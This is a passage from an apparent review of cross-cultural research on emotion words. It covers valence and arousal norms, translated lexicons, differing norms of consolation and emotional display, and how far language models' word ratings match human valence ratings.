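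The square roots of these percentages give the correlation between people's reported arousal and the arousal predicted from their valence, about 0.22 in Finland and 0.66 in Beijing. Knowing how pleasant a moment was would therefore help a good deal in guessing how activated someone in the Beijing sample felt, but would hardly help in the Finnish sample.

In Yik and colleagues' pooled data, arousal rose with pleasantness but not with unpleasantness. Many earlier studies had instead found a V-shaped pattern, in which neutral feelings are the calmest and arousal rises equally with pleasantness and unpleasantness.

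Their participants described their own feelings, so the results don't transfer directly to ratings of words. But the strength of the link between valence and arousal also varies in word ratings. A curve based on valence explained about 14% of the variance in arousal in Warriner and colleagues' American ratings and 34% in Sianipar and colleagues' Indonesian ratings, though the two lists contained different words.

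People from different cultures also agree less about arousal (how exciting or calming something is) than about valence when they report feelings rather than rate words. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, reports of evoked feelings from English and Japanese surveys correlated at 0.74 for valence and at about zero for arousal. The correlations for many specific feelings, including sadness, fear and amusement, were above 0.9.

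### English scores on translated words

Collecting new ratings in every language is expensive, so researchers often use translated lexicons, such as those made from Mohammad's NRC lexicon. Each translated word keeps its English score, and no speaker of the other language has rated it.

Cho, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China*, used the Chinese version to compare posts on Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo. They matched 2,191 users on each platform by age and gender, which gave them 2.4 million tweets and 177,042 Weibo posts. They subtracted 0.5 from every word's score, so that neutral became zero, and computed a score for each post:

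post valence = sum over words of (word's valence × word's share of the post)

If one word in a five-word post has a centred valence of 0.5 and the others are neutral, the post's valence is 0.1. Arousal is calculated in the same way.

On both Twitter and Weibo, posts with stronger valence tended to have higher arousal, and the increase was steeper on Twitter. Among unpleasant posts, each additional unit of negative valence was associated with 0.57 more units of arousal on Twitter and 0.40 on Weibo. Among pleasant posts, the corresponding figures were 0.18 and 0.09. Cho and colleagues conclude that American users express more intense emotion than Chinese users in both pleasant and unpleasant content.

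Cho and colleagues defend the translated lexicon mainly because it puts both languages on one scale. With two separate lexicons, an apparent cultural difference might come from different instructions or scoring methods. They tried a lexicon built for Chinese but dropped it for this reason. The concern is reasonable, since even English lexicons built by different methods can differ markedly. Cho and colleagues also cite the view that most affective norms are stable across languages.

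Because the translated lexicon reuses the English ratings, it cannot show whether Chinese speakers would rate the same word differently. Suppose a Chinese panel would score "obedience" at 0.7, while the English raters scored it at 0.4. The translated lexicon lists 0.4 in both languages, so a Weibo user who writes warmly about an obedient child gets a lower valence score for using the word. The method can still detect that Chinese users choose different words from Americans.

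Stability across languages also justifies the use of translated English scores better for valence than for arousal. Arousal correlations between languages are mostly around 0.6, so many Chinese words probably have a different arousal for Chinese readers than the English scores indicate. This matters for Cho and colleagues' main finding, which is about arousal. Each translated word keeps both its English valence and its English arousal, so the link between the two on Weibo partly reflects how the English raters connected them.

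Post length may also have contributed. Weibo posts averaged about 57 words and tweets about 16. A long post that mixes delight with horror can have neutral valence on average but high arousal, which makes the link between valence and arousal look weaker. Chinese users may still write less intensely than Americans, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

*Perception of Emotion Across Cultures* used a better compromise, translating the words but asking Mandarin speakers to rate them afresh. Speakers of two languages may still use a rating scale differently, but researchers can at least see where their judgements of a word diverge. The choice of lexicon matters just as much in tests of reward models, because comparing a model's scores for Chinese words with the translated NRC lexicon measures how well the model agrees with English speakers.

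## Do emotion words name the same emotions in every culture?

When researchers compare ratings of "anger" with ratings of its Spanish or Chinese translation, they assume that both words name the same feeling. Psychologists disagree about how safe this assumption is. Some think that anger, fear and a few other emotions are part of human biology and that languages mostly just label them differently. Others think that people learn emotion concepts, the categories they use to make sense of their feelings, from those around them. If these concepts differ between cultures, people rating a word and people rating its translation may be judging different things.

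### Three accounts of emotion

Basic emotion theory, developed mainly by the American psychologist Paul Ekman, treats a small set of emotions as innate. Tracy and Robins, in *Emerging Insights Into the Nature and Function of Pride*, list them as anger, disgust, happiness, fear, sadness and surprise, and say each has a nonverbal expression that people everywhere recognise. On this view, many languages have a word for anger because all humans feel anger. The theory allows for cultural differences, but its supporters have seldom tried to predict them.

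According to psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, no emotion has its own mechanism. The brain continually interprets signals from the body and the surroundings using similar past experiences. A pounding heart may become part of fear on a dark street and part of excitement before a concert.

Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, compare emotion categories to categories like food. A dandelion can be a salad leaf, a weed or a flower, depending on what a person wants to do with it, and nothing in the plant's chemistry makes it a weed. Similarly, two instances of anger need not share a heart rate, a facial expression or a pattern of brain activity. They may instead share a goal or a meaning that people have learned to treat as equivalent. Since people learn these groupings partly from their culture, another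 culture may group feelings differently.

Russell's position lies between these two. He holds that core affect, the blend of valence and arousal, is common to everyone, and that people turn it into particular emotions by interpreting and categorising it. Two people could therefore feel equally bad and agitated, yet one might call the feeling anger while the other uses a word with no English equivalent.

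Barrett's theory began close to Russell's. In an earlier version, called the conceptual act theory, the mind made emotions by categorising affect. Barrett and Lida now regard valence and arousal as summary features that the brain computes while making sense of its signals, rather than as the raw material of emotion. This change matters a good deal for brain research but less for word ratings, since in both versions people can agree that a feeling is unpleasant without agreeing on which emotion it is.

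### Faces and brains

The classic evidence for basic emotions comes from faces. In an early study, people in a remote part of Papua New Guinea matched posed facial expressions to emotional situations about as well as North Americans did. Critics reply that the method helped participants choose the expected face. Studies that train participants first, or make them choose from a short list, tend to find universal recognition, while studies with fewer constraints find more cultural variation. Someone asked to match one of a few photographs to a story about a death could succeed by choosing the most unpleasant face, which requires a sense of valence but no concept of sadness.

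A study of pride answers part of this criticism, because it recorded what people did spontaneously. Penn State's *Pride* describes how researchers compared sighted athletes with athletes who had lost their sight later in life and athletes blind from birth, scoring how strongly each one smiled, tilted back the head and held out the arms after winning or losing. Athletes blind from birth also showed the pride display when they won, and they could not have learned it by watching anyone. This is good evidence that the display is innate, but weaker evidence for a shared concept of pride, because people in two cultures could both throw out their arms in victory and still disagree about what pride is and whether it is good to feel.

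Constructionists' best evidence is the lack of an agreed "fingerprint" for any specific emotion. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* reports that decades of brain imaging, facial coding and physiological measurement have not produced one, though it also cites an analysis that points the other way. Defenders of basic emotions can reply that the instruments are too coarse, and they point to circuits such as the one around the amygdala that produces fight-or-flight responses to threats. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that Barrett relies too heavily on signals from inside the body. In his theory, emotions are states that rewards and punishments produce, and their function is to give an animal goals to act on.

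In 2025, Karlijn van Heijst, Mariska Kret and Annemie Ploeger proposed reconciling basic emotion theory with the theory of constructed emotion, using the first to explain the body's regulatory states and the second to explain the feelings that arise from them. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected this proposal in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, arguing that the split between objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory.

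Neither side's brain evidence settles whether "anger" and its translations mean the same thing. Even if every human brain has a circuit for rage, a language could still use one word for both rage and envy. Researchers therefore have to study how people group emotions, and the largest attempt so far used dictionaries.

### Emotions that share a word

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compared emotion concepts across 2,474 languages. It relied on colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. English, for example, uses "funny" for both "humorous" and "odd". Persian has a word, *ænduh*, for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has a word, *dard*, for both grief and anxiety. Languages often colexify concepts that their speakers see as similar, so Persian speakers may think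 of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

The researchers used a database of 2,439 concepts, 24 of which were emotions. They built one network of emotions for all the languages and one for each of 20 language families, such as Indo-European and Austronesian. Each emotion was a point, and two emotions were linked if any language in the network used one word for both. The more languages did so, the stronger the link. An algorithm then divided each network into communities, which are clusters of emotions with more links to one another than to the rest.

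The study compared two families' communities using the adjusted Rand index, which equals 1 if the groupings are identical and averages 0 if they agree only by chance. Suppose one family groups anger with hate and envy, and fear with anxiety and grief. If a second family differs only by grouping envy with fear, anxiety and grief, the index is 0.32. If it also moves fear into the group with anger and hate, the index is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

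Across all 190 pairs of families, the index averaged 0.09 for emotion concepts and 0.35 for colour concepts, which Jackson and colleagues analysed in the same way. Some of the emotion networks had few links, which can make the index artificially low, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only groupings that were more alike than chance would produce. The averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours, so emotions still varied more.

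Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family. Anger was close to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian languages. Language families that were geographically closer tended to have more similar groupings of emotions, as one would expect if people pick up emotion concepts from their ancestors and neighbours. But distance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in similarity (r = −0.26).

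Valence still helped predict how the networks grouped emotions. Jackson and colleagues had 200 online participants rate the emotion concepts, along with five neutral words such as "ordinary", on six dimensions: valence, activation (also called arousal), dominance, certainty, sociality, and whether the emotion makes people approach or avoid things. They used the ratings to predict which community each emotion belonged to, then removed one dimension at a time to measure how much worse the predictions became. On a standard measure, removing valence worsened the fit by an average of 324 points, and removing activation worsened it by 209. Removing any other dimension worsened it by no more than 36. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 language families they could test, and activation mattered most in the other six.

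Few communities therefore mixed pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones. The exceptions included the Austronesian languages that use one word for "pity" and "love". Jackson took a position close to Russell's in Popular Science's *Emotions may be universal, but they aren't easy to translate*, saying that emotion has some universal building blocks but that how people build on them depends on their upbringing and culture.

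The valence result is limited as evidence about valence norms because all the ratings came from one panel, and the researchers applied them to every language family. The analysis shows that most families separate the emotions this panel found pleasant from those it found unpleasant. Because nobody asked speakers of Austronesian languages for ratings, it cannot show whether they find pity pleasant.

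### Are shared words evidence of shared concepts?

Colexification is an indirect measure of how people think. Russian uses one word, *ruka*, for both the hand and the arm, but Russians can tell a hand from an arm. *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* reports that language families differ strikingly in which body parts share a word, even though people everywhere have much the same body. Some of the variation in emotion words could likewise reflect differences in vocabulary rather than in concepts. The database also depends on translators, who had to decide which words in each language meant "anger" or "grief".

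The comparison with colours only partly answers this objection. It makes large differences in every subject a less likely result of the method, but accidents of vocabulary could still affect emotion words more than colour words. Checking colexification against other evidence gives better support. Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021) argue in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning* that the networks carry information about how words feel to people, as well as about their dictionary meanings.

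Researchers can also compare languages without using shared words. In *A Cross-linguistic Study into the Contribution of Affective Connotation*, De Deyne, Cabana and colleagues had speakers of English, Mandarin and Río de la Plata Spanish judge how closely words were related. Valence was one of the main factors organising their judgements in all three languages. For abstract words, the researchers also found the culture-specific connotations they had predicted. These results are similar to those from shared words, but they cover three languages instead of thousands.

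*Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (Celen, van Rijn and colleagues, 2025) uses songs to compare emotion words across languages. People in Brazil, South Korea and the United States suggested emotion words for pop music in their own languages, and other participants then rated the same 60 songs on the most emotional of those words. If a Korean word and an English word apply to the same songs, they probably mean something similar. Words for pleasant, energetic feelings matched well across the three countries, while others varied more. Machine translation often missed what a word meant in descriptions of music.

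### "Frustration" in four languages

Soriano and Ogarkova (2025), in *The meaning of 'frustration' across languages*, found that the English word "frustration" is much closer to anger than Spanish *frustración*, French *frustration* and German *Frustration* are, even though these three words are its most common translations in the proceedings of the European Parliament.

In one of four studies, native speakers rated how likely each of 95 features was to be part of an emotion word's meaning. The features included feeling weak, speaking loudly and wanting to withdraw. The researchers then correlated the profile of "frustration" with the profiles of typical anger words in the same language.

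| Language | Raters | Correlation of "frustration" with anger words |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | *annoyed* 0.83, *angry* 0.75 |
| French | 91 | *colère* 0.59 |
| Spanish | 83 | *rabia* 0.42, *ira* 0.27 |
| German | 44 | *Zorn* 0.41, *Wut* 0.14, *Ärger* 0.13 |

When Soriano and Ogarkova grouped all 28 anger words by similarity, the Spanish, French and German words for frustration formed a small group with English "resentment", but English "frustration" fell into the large group with "angry", *colère* and *Wut*. Raters linked the small group with weakness, a slumped posture and being alone, and the large group with loud, fast speech and a raised chin. These are averages for whole groups, so English speakers may not associate "frustration" itself with a raised chin.

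The other studies support the same conclusion. When people read about situations such as a computer crashing before a deadline, English speakers said they would feel frustrated about as often as they said angry. Speakers of the other languages mentioned frustration much less often than their main anger word, though the groups had only 11 to 17 people. English speakers also use similar metaphors for anger and frustration, describing both as a kind of insanity or a force of nature. Spanish speakers use these metaphors more often for *ira* than for *frustración*, which they more often describe as an illness or an opponent.

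In a large collection of web text, the noun that English speakers used most similarly to "frustration" was "anger". In each of the other languages, the five closest nouns included no anger words, and the top ones came from the sadness and fear families. But in news articles in all four languages, the emotion word that most often appeared in the same sentence as "frustration" was a word for anger, so *frustración* doesn't simply mean sadness. Outside English, the word seems to cover a weaker, more helpless kind of anger as well as some kinds of disappointment and distress. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) found a similar contrast between English and both Spanish and French inside three language models.

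Soriano and Ogarkova explain the difference through appraisals, the judgements people make about a situation as they react to it. "Frustration" originally meant being blocked from a goal. People tend to become angry if they think they can do something about the obstacle, and sad or afraid if they think they can't. The researchers suggest that the English word came to imply the first judgement, perhaps because British and American culture values assertiveness and individual achievement. The explanation fits their results, but they did not measure these appraisals directly, and the link to culture is speculative. They also stress that they describe typical meanings, and that the four words may mean exactly the same thing in a given sentence.

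### Pride

A common prediction is that people in individualist societies value pride in personal success, while people in collectivist societies distrust it because it sets one person above the group. *Exploring the cultural conceptualization of emotions across national language varieties* (Soares da Silva, 2020) reviews some studies that support this. Spanish participants associated pride with more negative feelings than Dutch participants did, and Chinese participants viewed pride in achievements that benefited others more favorably than pride in their own achievements.

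The broadest comparison found less variation. In *The meaning of pride across cultures*, Van Osch, Breugelmans and colleagues studied the meaning of "pride" in 23 countries and concluded that cultural differences were limited and mostly concerned how people express pride rather than how they experience it. Some differences ran against the usual prediction, since participants in Eastern countries associated pride more strongly with showing off and wanting to be the centre of attention than Western participants did. The most important cultural dimension was power distance, or how far people accept inequalities of power, rather than individualism. Pride was more negative where power distance was higher.

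Later work on language models has been less cautious. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) assumed that English "pride" should have a higher valence than its Japanese equivalent because Americans accept pride more than Japanese people do. This assumption treats an emotion norm as evidence of a valence norm, but people can find pride very pleasant and still think it is wrong to feel or show it.

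The meaning of "pride" can also vary within a single language. In 488 uses of *orgulho* (pride) and *vaidade* (vanity) from blogs, Soares da Silva found that writers in Portugal more often described pride in other people, while Brazilians more often described pride in themselves. In Italy, northerners typically feel *orgoglio* about their own actions, but southerners can also feel it about their relatives' actions. Southerners also associate more negative feelings with the word. Individualism does not explain every difference. Pride has a more negative valence in British English than in Polish, although British culture is more individualist. Polish pride may be more positive because it is more communal.

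### What this means for valence norms

Two populations can give a word and its translation the same valence while meaning different things. English and Spanish speakers might both rate their word for frustration at 2.5 on a nine-point scale, because being blocked from a goal is unpleasant in either language. But the English word suggests someone ready to push back, while the Spanish word may suggest someone who feels defeated. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord has ignored her for weeks and she feels *frustrada*. A reward model that treats the word as equivalent to "frustrated" may favour a reply that drafts a stern complaint, when she wanted encouragement first.

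The same problem affects arousal. Soriano and Ogarkova cite earlier research in which English "despair" was low in arousal but its Spanish cognate *desesperación* was high. Some of the differences in arousal between languages may therefore arise because the words name different states, rather than because speakers find the same state more or less exciting.

Two populations can also give different scores because they have different concepts in mind. If British raters gave "pride" a 5 and Polish raters gave its translation a 7, the British raters might enjoy the same feeling less, or they might be thinking of arrogance while the Polish raters think of a family's or community's success. In the second case, the two groups could agree completely about how pleasant arrogance is and how pleasant that success is.

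Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to rate situations as well as words. A simple start would be to put a word's sense in brackets, as Scott and colleagues did, and collect separate ratings for "pride (in your child's success)" and "pride (boasting)". If the gap between the populations disappeared, the word's usual meaning would be the likely cause. If it remained, the populations would probably differ in how pleasant they find the feeling itself. Translated lexicons cannot be used for this test because they give *orgulho* the same valence for readers in Lisbon and São Paulo.

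## Do cultures agree on which feelings to show and how to console?

Judging empathy requires emotion norms as well as word valence, whether the judge is a person or a reward model, because people who agree that joy is pleasant may disagree about whether to try to cheer up someone in mourning.

In *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions*, students in Hong Kong and the Netherlands rated each emotion for pleasantness, arousal and social engagement. They also judged whether their society saw it as appropriate, valued and approved of. More pleasant emotions tended to receive more approval in both places, but the link between pleasantness and how far people valued and approved of an emotion was stronger in the Netherlands. Valence ratings alone would therefore be a worse guide to approval in Hong Kong. The results don't cover negative emotions such as grief or anger.

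### Excitement, calm and ideal affect

Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes actual affect, the states people feel, from ideal affect, the states they would like to feel. In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006) controlled for actual affect and found that European Americans and Asian Americans valued excitement and other high-arousal pleasant states more than Hong Kong Chinese did. European Americans also valued calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did. Chinese Americans, who Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) note are oriented to both cultures, valued excitement more than people in Hong Kong and calm more than European Americans.

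Valence does not separate excitement from calm. A reward model could therefore match a valence lexicon perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between exclamation marks and quiet good wishes when a user shares news of a promotion.

Whether people prefer excitement or calm does not depend only on whether their society is individualist or collectivist. According to *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, Latin Americans value excitement over calm because lively positive expression helps their relationships, whereas East Asians want excitement less because it can harm theirs.

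*A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas by combining 124 datasets from different research teams, with more than 31,000 participants. The results were consistent with the 2006 paper, including its claim that ideal and actual affect are distinct. For example, participants rated "happy" 4.32 on average for how they wanted to feel and 3.34 for how they did feel, with most teams using a scale from 1 to 5.

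The paper's evidence from Africa is thin. Its *Supplemental Materials* list only one African country, Ghana, with 208 people. About a third of the participants were European American or European Canadian, and about 27% were East Asian.

### American and German sympathy cards

People also differ in which feelings they want to avoid, and this may matter more for consolation. In *The negative feelings that people want to avoid*, Koopmann-Holm (2013) asked 119 European American and 104 German students how often they wanted to avoid each of 37 states, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). To allow for differences in how people use rating scales, she subtracted each person's average rating from their rating of each state. On this adjusted scale, the Americans wanted to avoid states such as sadness and loneliness more than the Germans did, with averages of 1.27 and 0.91.

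Americans and Germans still overlapped a great deal. Nationality explained between 3% and 6% of the variation in how much people wanted to avoid negative feelings, depending on the kind of feeling. Even at 6%, the American in a randomly chosen American-German pair would have the stronger wish to avoid them only about 64% of the time.

Koopmann-Holm then compared 198 American and 246 German sympathy cards. A word-counting program classed 2.9% of the words on American cards as about sadness or death, compared with 7.3% on German cards. Words for positive feelings and optimism made up 3.5% of the American text and 1.35% of the German. Living things, such as flowers in bloom, appeared on 66% of American cards and 35% of German cards, while dying things, such as shrivelled leaves, appeared on 3% of American cards and 16% of German cards. The wording of cards for new babies showed no such difference,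 so American cards are not more cheerful on every occasion.

American cards averaged 39 words and German cards only 10, so a typical American card may contain as many words about sadness or death as a German one, even if they make up a smaller percentage of its text. Two research assistants also read the cards for meaning, and Koopmann-Holm adjusted their results for length. After that adjustment, the odds that a card acknowledged grief were about half as high for American cards as for German ones. The clearest difference was in encouragement meant to lift the mourner's mood, where the odds were about 13 times as high for American cards.

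Card companies could have misjudged their customers, so Koopmann-Holm also asked 97 European American and 93 German students to imagine that an acquaintance's father had died. The students saw three pairs of cards, rated how comfortable they would feel sending each card, and chose one from each pair, much as a rater chooses between two replies for preference data. Americans felt less comfortable than Germans sending cards that focused on the loss, with lines such as "words will not lighten a heavy heart". Their stronger wish to avoid negative feelings statistically accounted for part of the gap. The groups did not differ significantly in religiousness or belief in an afterlife, so these are unlikely to explain it. However, Americans' ratings of the three sadder cards were barely consistent with one another (reliability 0.29), so their average is a noisy measure.

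In *Focusing on the negative*, Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014) provide better evidence of cause and effect. They randomly assigned American and German participants to push negative images away or pull them closer, then had them pick a card for the acquaintance. In both countries, those who had pushed the images away were less likely to choose a card with negative content. This suggests that wanting to avoid negative feelings can change how a person consoles someone, but the experiment does not show how much of the difference between the countries this wish explains.

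### What comforts the person who is grieving?

A card that the sender feels comfortable sending may not comfort the mourner, so Koopmann-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues (2021), in *What constitutes a compassionate response?*, asked 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting they would find various cards. Americans found cards with negative content less comforting than Germans did, and cards with positive content more comforting. The norms of senders and recipients thus seem to match within each country, and a well-meant card sent from one country to the other could disappoint. A reward for making users feel better might suit the American pattern, but it could penalise a reply that a German mourner would find more compassionate.

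Americans may still dislike some attempts to cheer them up. In *Consoling the Bereaved*, 105 bereaved young adults generally ranked advice and attempts to minimise their feelings as unhelpful. They preferred people who were present, were willing to listen and expressed care. An American mourner may find comfort in a card that recalls happy memories but not in one that plays down the loss.

*Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025) extended this research to 59 American and 55 Mexican students. The Mexicans were less keen to avoid negative feelings. When asked for the most compassionate response to someone who had lost a loved one, about 16% of the Mexicans (roughly nine people) mentioned sharing the person's feelings or experiences, compared with 3% of the Americans (roughly two). About 40% of answers in both groups expressed love and kindness.

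The students also looked at 300 pairs of faces overlaid with random visual noise and chose the more compassionate face in each pair. Averaging the noise patterns a student chose gives a rough picture of how that student imagines a compassionate face. Research assistants rated these pictures from 0 to 1 for happiness and sadness. The American pictures averaged 0.48 for happiness and 0.12 for sadness, while the Mexican pictures averaged 0.25 and 0.27. The Americans seem to imagine a compassionate face as mainly a kind smile, and the Mexicans as an even mixture of a kind smile and sadness.

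This closely replicates an earlier result from Ecuador, but the two groups started from different faces, a White one for the Americans and a Latina one for the Mexicans. If one face looked slightly happier to begin with, that could have contributed to the difference. The wish to avoid negative feelings, together with the importance people placed on sharing emotion, helped to explain the difference in sadness, though only just, but contrary to prediction did not explain the difference in happiness. Koopmann-Holm was an author of both this study and the German ones, so replications by unconnected teams would be valuable.

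### Asking for support

Consolation also depends on how people let others know that they are suffering. Heejung Kim, David Sherman and Shelley Taylor concluded in a 2008 review that Asians and Asian Americans are more reluctant than European Americans to ask those close to them for help, because they worry more about harming the relationship. The review also found that they benefit more from support that doesn't require them to talk about their distress, such as spending time with friends. An assistant that asks a bereaved user "Would you like to tell me about him?" follows a norm that many European Americans share, but some other users might prefer company without being asked to talk.

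People from different cultures may also describe distress differently. *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress* found that Koreans felt more sympathy for accounts of distress that mentioned physical symptoms than for accounts that used only emotional terms, while Americans felt about equal sympathy for both. A judge of empathy that recognises distress only from words such as "sad" could therefore overlook the distress of a user who writes about headaches and a tight chest.

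Americans in that study unexpectedly reported more sympathy overall than Koreans did. In two of the three studies in *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain*, British participants reported more negative feelings than East Asian participants when seeing others in pain, whereas earlier research had found more personal distress among people of East Asian origin. The British participants also reported more concern for people in social pain but judged those people's feelings less accurately. Which group seems more empathetic thus depends on what researchers measure, which is also a problem for anyone designing an empathy score.

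### Engaging and disengaging emotions

Cultural psychologists also classify feelings by their role in relationships. Engaging emotions stress ties to others and include friendliness, closeness, guilt and shame. Disengaging emotions stress the separate self and include pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration. Both categories contain pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so valence does not distinguish them.

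Salvador, Carlier and colleagues (2020), in *Emotionally Expressive Interdependence in Latin America*, investigated which of these emotions people show. Their first study had 598 adult participants: 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, who later gave the survey to language models, describe it in detail. Participants considered four situations:

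- They did well on an exam or assignment.
- They did badly on an important one.
- They learned that something good had happened to friends or family.
- They learned that something bad had happened to friends or family.

Participants imagined discussing each situation with friends and family. They rated how strongly they would show 12 emotions through gestures or facial expressions, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). Eight were the engaging and disengaging emotions listed above, and the other four were happy, elated, calm and unhappy.

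Overall, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. But the groups showed opposite patterns only when pleasant and unpleasant emotions were combined. Among pleasant emotions, both groups expressed engaging ones more strongly, and the gap was larger for Latin Americans. Among unpleasant emotions, both expressed disengaging ones more strongly, and the gap was larger for European Americans.

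This can happen in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose Latin Americans rate pleasant engaging emotions 1.2 points above pleasant disengaging ones, and unpleasant engaging emotions 0.4 points below unpleasant disengaging ones. Their average gap is (1.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.4 in favour of engaging emotions. If the corresponding figures for European Americans are 0.4 above and 0.8 below, their average gap is 0.2 in favour of disengaging emotions. The two groups then have opposite overall preferences, even though both would rather show friendliness than pride, and anger than guilt.

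Latin Americans also expressed both kinds of emotion more strongly than European Americans did. The European American preference for disengaging emotions is therefore relative to the other feelings they show. It doesn't mean that they show more pride or anger than Latin Americans, or that Americans want less warmth from an assistant.

Latin Americans expressed closeness and friendliness particularly when something bad had happened to others, which is when people need consoling. European Americans favoured pride and similar feelings, especially when something good had happened to themselves. A second study, which had about 550 participants according to the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023), replicated the contrast with Colombians and a new American sample. It also included Japanese participants, who expressed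 positive emotions less than both other groups but tended more to express guilt and shame.

Salvador and colleagues interpret the results as two styles of interdependence, an expressive one in Latin America and a more restrained one in Japan. That interpretation is less certain than the ratings. *Outside the “Cultural Binary”* argues for revising the common assumption that collectivist values go with an interdependent sense of self.

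The samples also differed in age, averaging 37 years for the Americans, 26 for the Mexicans and 24 for the Chileans, although Salvador and colleagues found no systematic effect of age, social class or region of upbringing. Answers varied widely within each country too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this spread with an index that equals 1 if everyone chooses the same point on the six-point scale and 6 if people use all the points equally. It averaged 4.94 for the Americans and 5.26 for both the Mexicans and the Chileans. Some of that spread may come from differences between the four situations, but a person's nationality would still be a weak predictor of their answer.

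### Display rules and behaviour

Display rules are norms about which feelings people show, as opposed to which they have. Paul Ekman and his colleagues used the idea to explain why people in some countries recognised posed expressions less often. According to a textbook published by Open Oregon, 95% of Americans matched a smile with "happiness", compared with 69% of Sumatrans. This is indirect evidence of display rules, since recognising an expression differs from deciding whether to show it.

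*Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* describes a later study that asked people which emotions they would show. People high in individualism expressed their emotions more and suppressed them less, except for sadness, which they suppressed more. This exception fits the American preference for encouraging sympathy cards. The study asked about anger, contempt and disgust but not about shame, worry or guilt, so its list of unpleasant emotions favoured those that individualists may be most willing to show. Salvador and colleagues found that Latin Americans were more expressive than European Americans, which is another reason to doubt that individualists are more expressive in general.

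Most of this evidence comes from what people say they feel or would do. Tsai recalls an early study in which European Americans and Chinese Americans both believed that Chinese Americans would show more respect to older adults. In the laboratory, however, the two groups treated older people with equal respect. Surveys can therefore measure a shared stereotype rather than a difference in behaviour.

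Negotiation experiments partly avoid this problem by recording what people concede. *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace* cites research in which European Americans conceded more to an angry opponent, while people of East Asian backgrounds conceded less. Participants' views on whether the anger was appropriate explained their responses. Display rules can therefore influence decisions, although bargaining with a stranger is very different from comforting a friend.

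National averages can also miss differences between groups in the same country. In *Feeling Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Han Chinese reported more mixed emotions about a pleasant event than Mongolian Chinese did. Hernandez and colleagues caution that their university students may not represent rural or Indigenous Mexicans. If developers gave a reward model one emotion norm for each country, each norm could fit the students surveyed better than many of the people who use the assistant.

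## Whose valence ratings do pretrained language models match?

A base model learns which words are pleasant before any rater compares a pair of replies. Researchers have tested this by asking a language model to rate words and correlating its answers with human valence norms, or by training a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the norms from the language model's internal activity. Both tests show that language models order words from unpleasant to pleasant much as people do. Most populations order words so similarly that it is harder to tell which population's ratings the models match.

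### Word vectors and ValNorm

A forerunner of both tests used word vectors, the lists of numbers that Plisiecki also worked with. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, compared each word's vector with those of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words that psychologists had chosen:

score = (average similarity to the pleasant words − average similarity to the unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all 50 similarities

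The scores correlated at up to 0.88 with college students' ratings of 399 English words from a list published in 1986. Toney-Wails and Caliskan then compared vectors in seven languages with ratings collected in each language. The correlations ranged from 0.73 in Turkish to 0.87 in English. They concluded that cultures widely share valence norms.

ValNorm's word list made agreement likely. Of its 399 words, 381 also appear in both ANEW and Warriner and colleagues' lexicon, and the three sets of ratings correlate at 0.97 or higher. Few of the words have a disputed valence. Human ratings from different languages also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95 between English and Spanish. Spanish vectors that correlate at 0.83 with Spanish ratings might therefore match the English ratings just as well. ValNorm shows that ordinary text carries a strong signal about valence, but not which group's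 ratings that signal matches best.

### Asking a model to rate words

In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 9 how reading each of 13,914 English words makes a person feel. They averaged the possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 60% to "7" and 40% to "6", the word's rating is 6.6.

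| Valence ratings | Warriner and colleagues | Glasgow Norms | NRC VAD (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Warriner and colleagues | – | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Glasgow Norms | 0.92 | – | 0.90 |

GPT-4o agreed with each list about as well as the lists agreed with one another. (The agreement of 0.86 between Warriner and colleagues' lexicon and the NRC one is a little higher than the 0.81 that Mohammad reported.) The model came closest to the Glasgow Norms, but this is weak evidence that its ratings reflect Scottish norms in particular, since the other two human lists were also closer to the Glasgow Norms than to each other. The Glasgow list is shorter, and its words may be easier to agree about.

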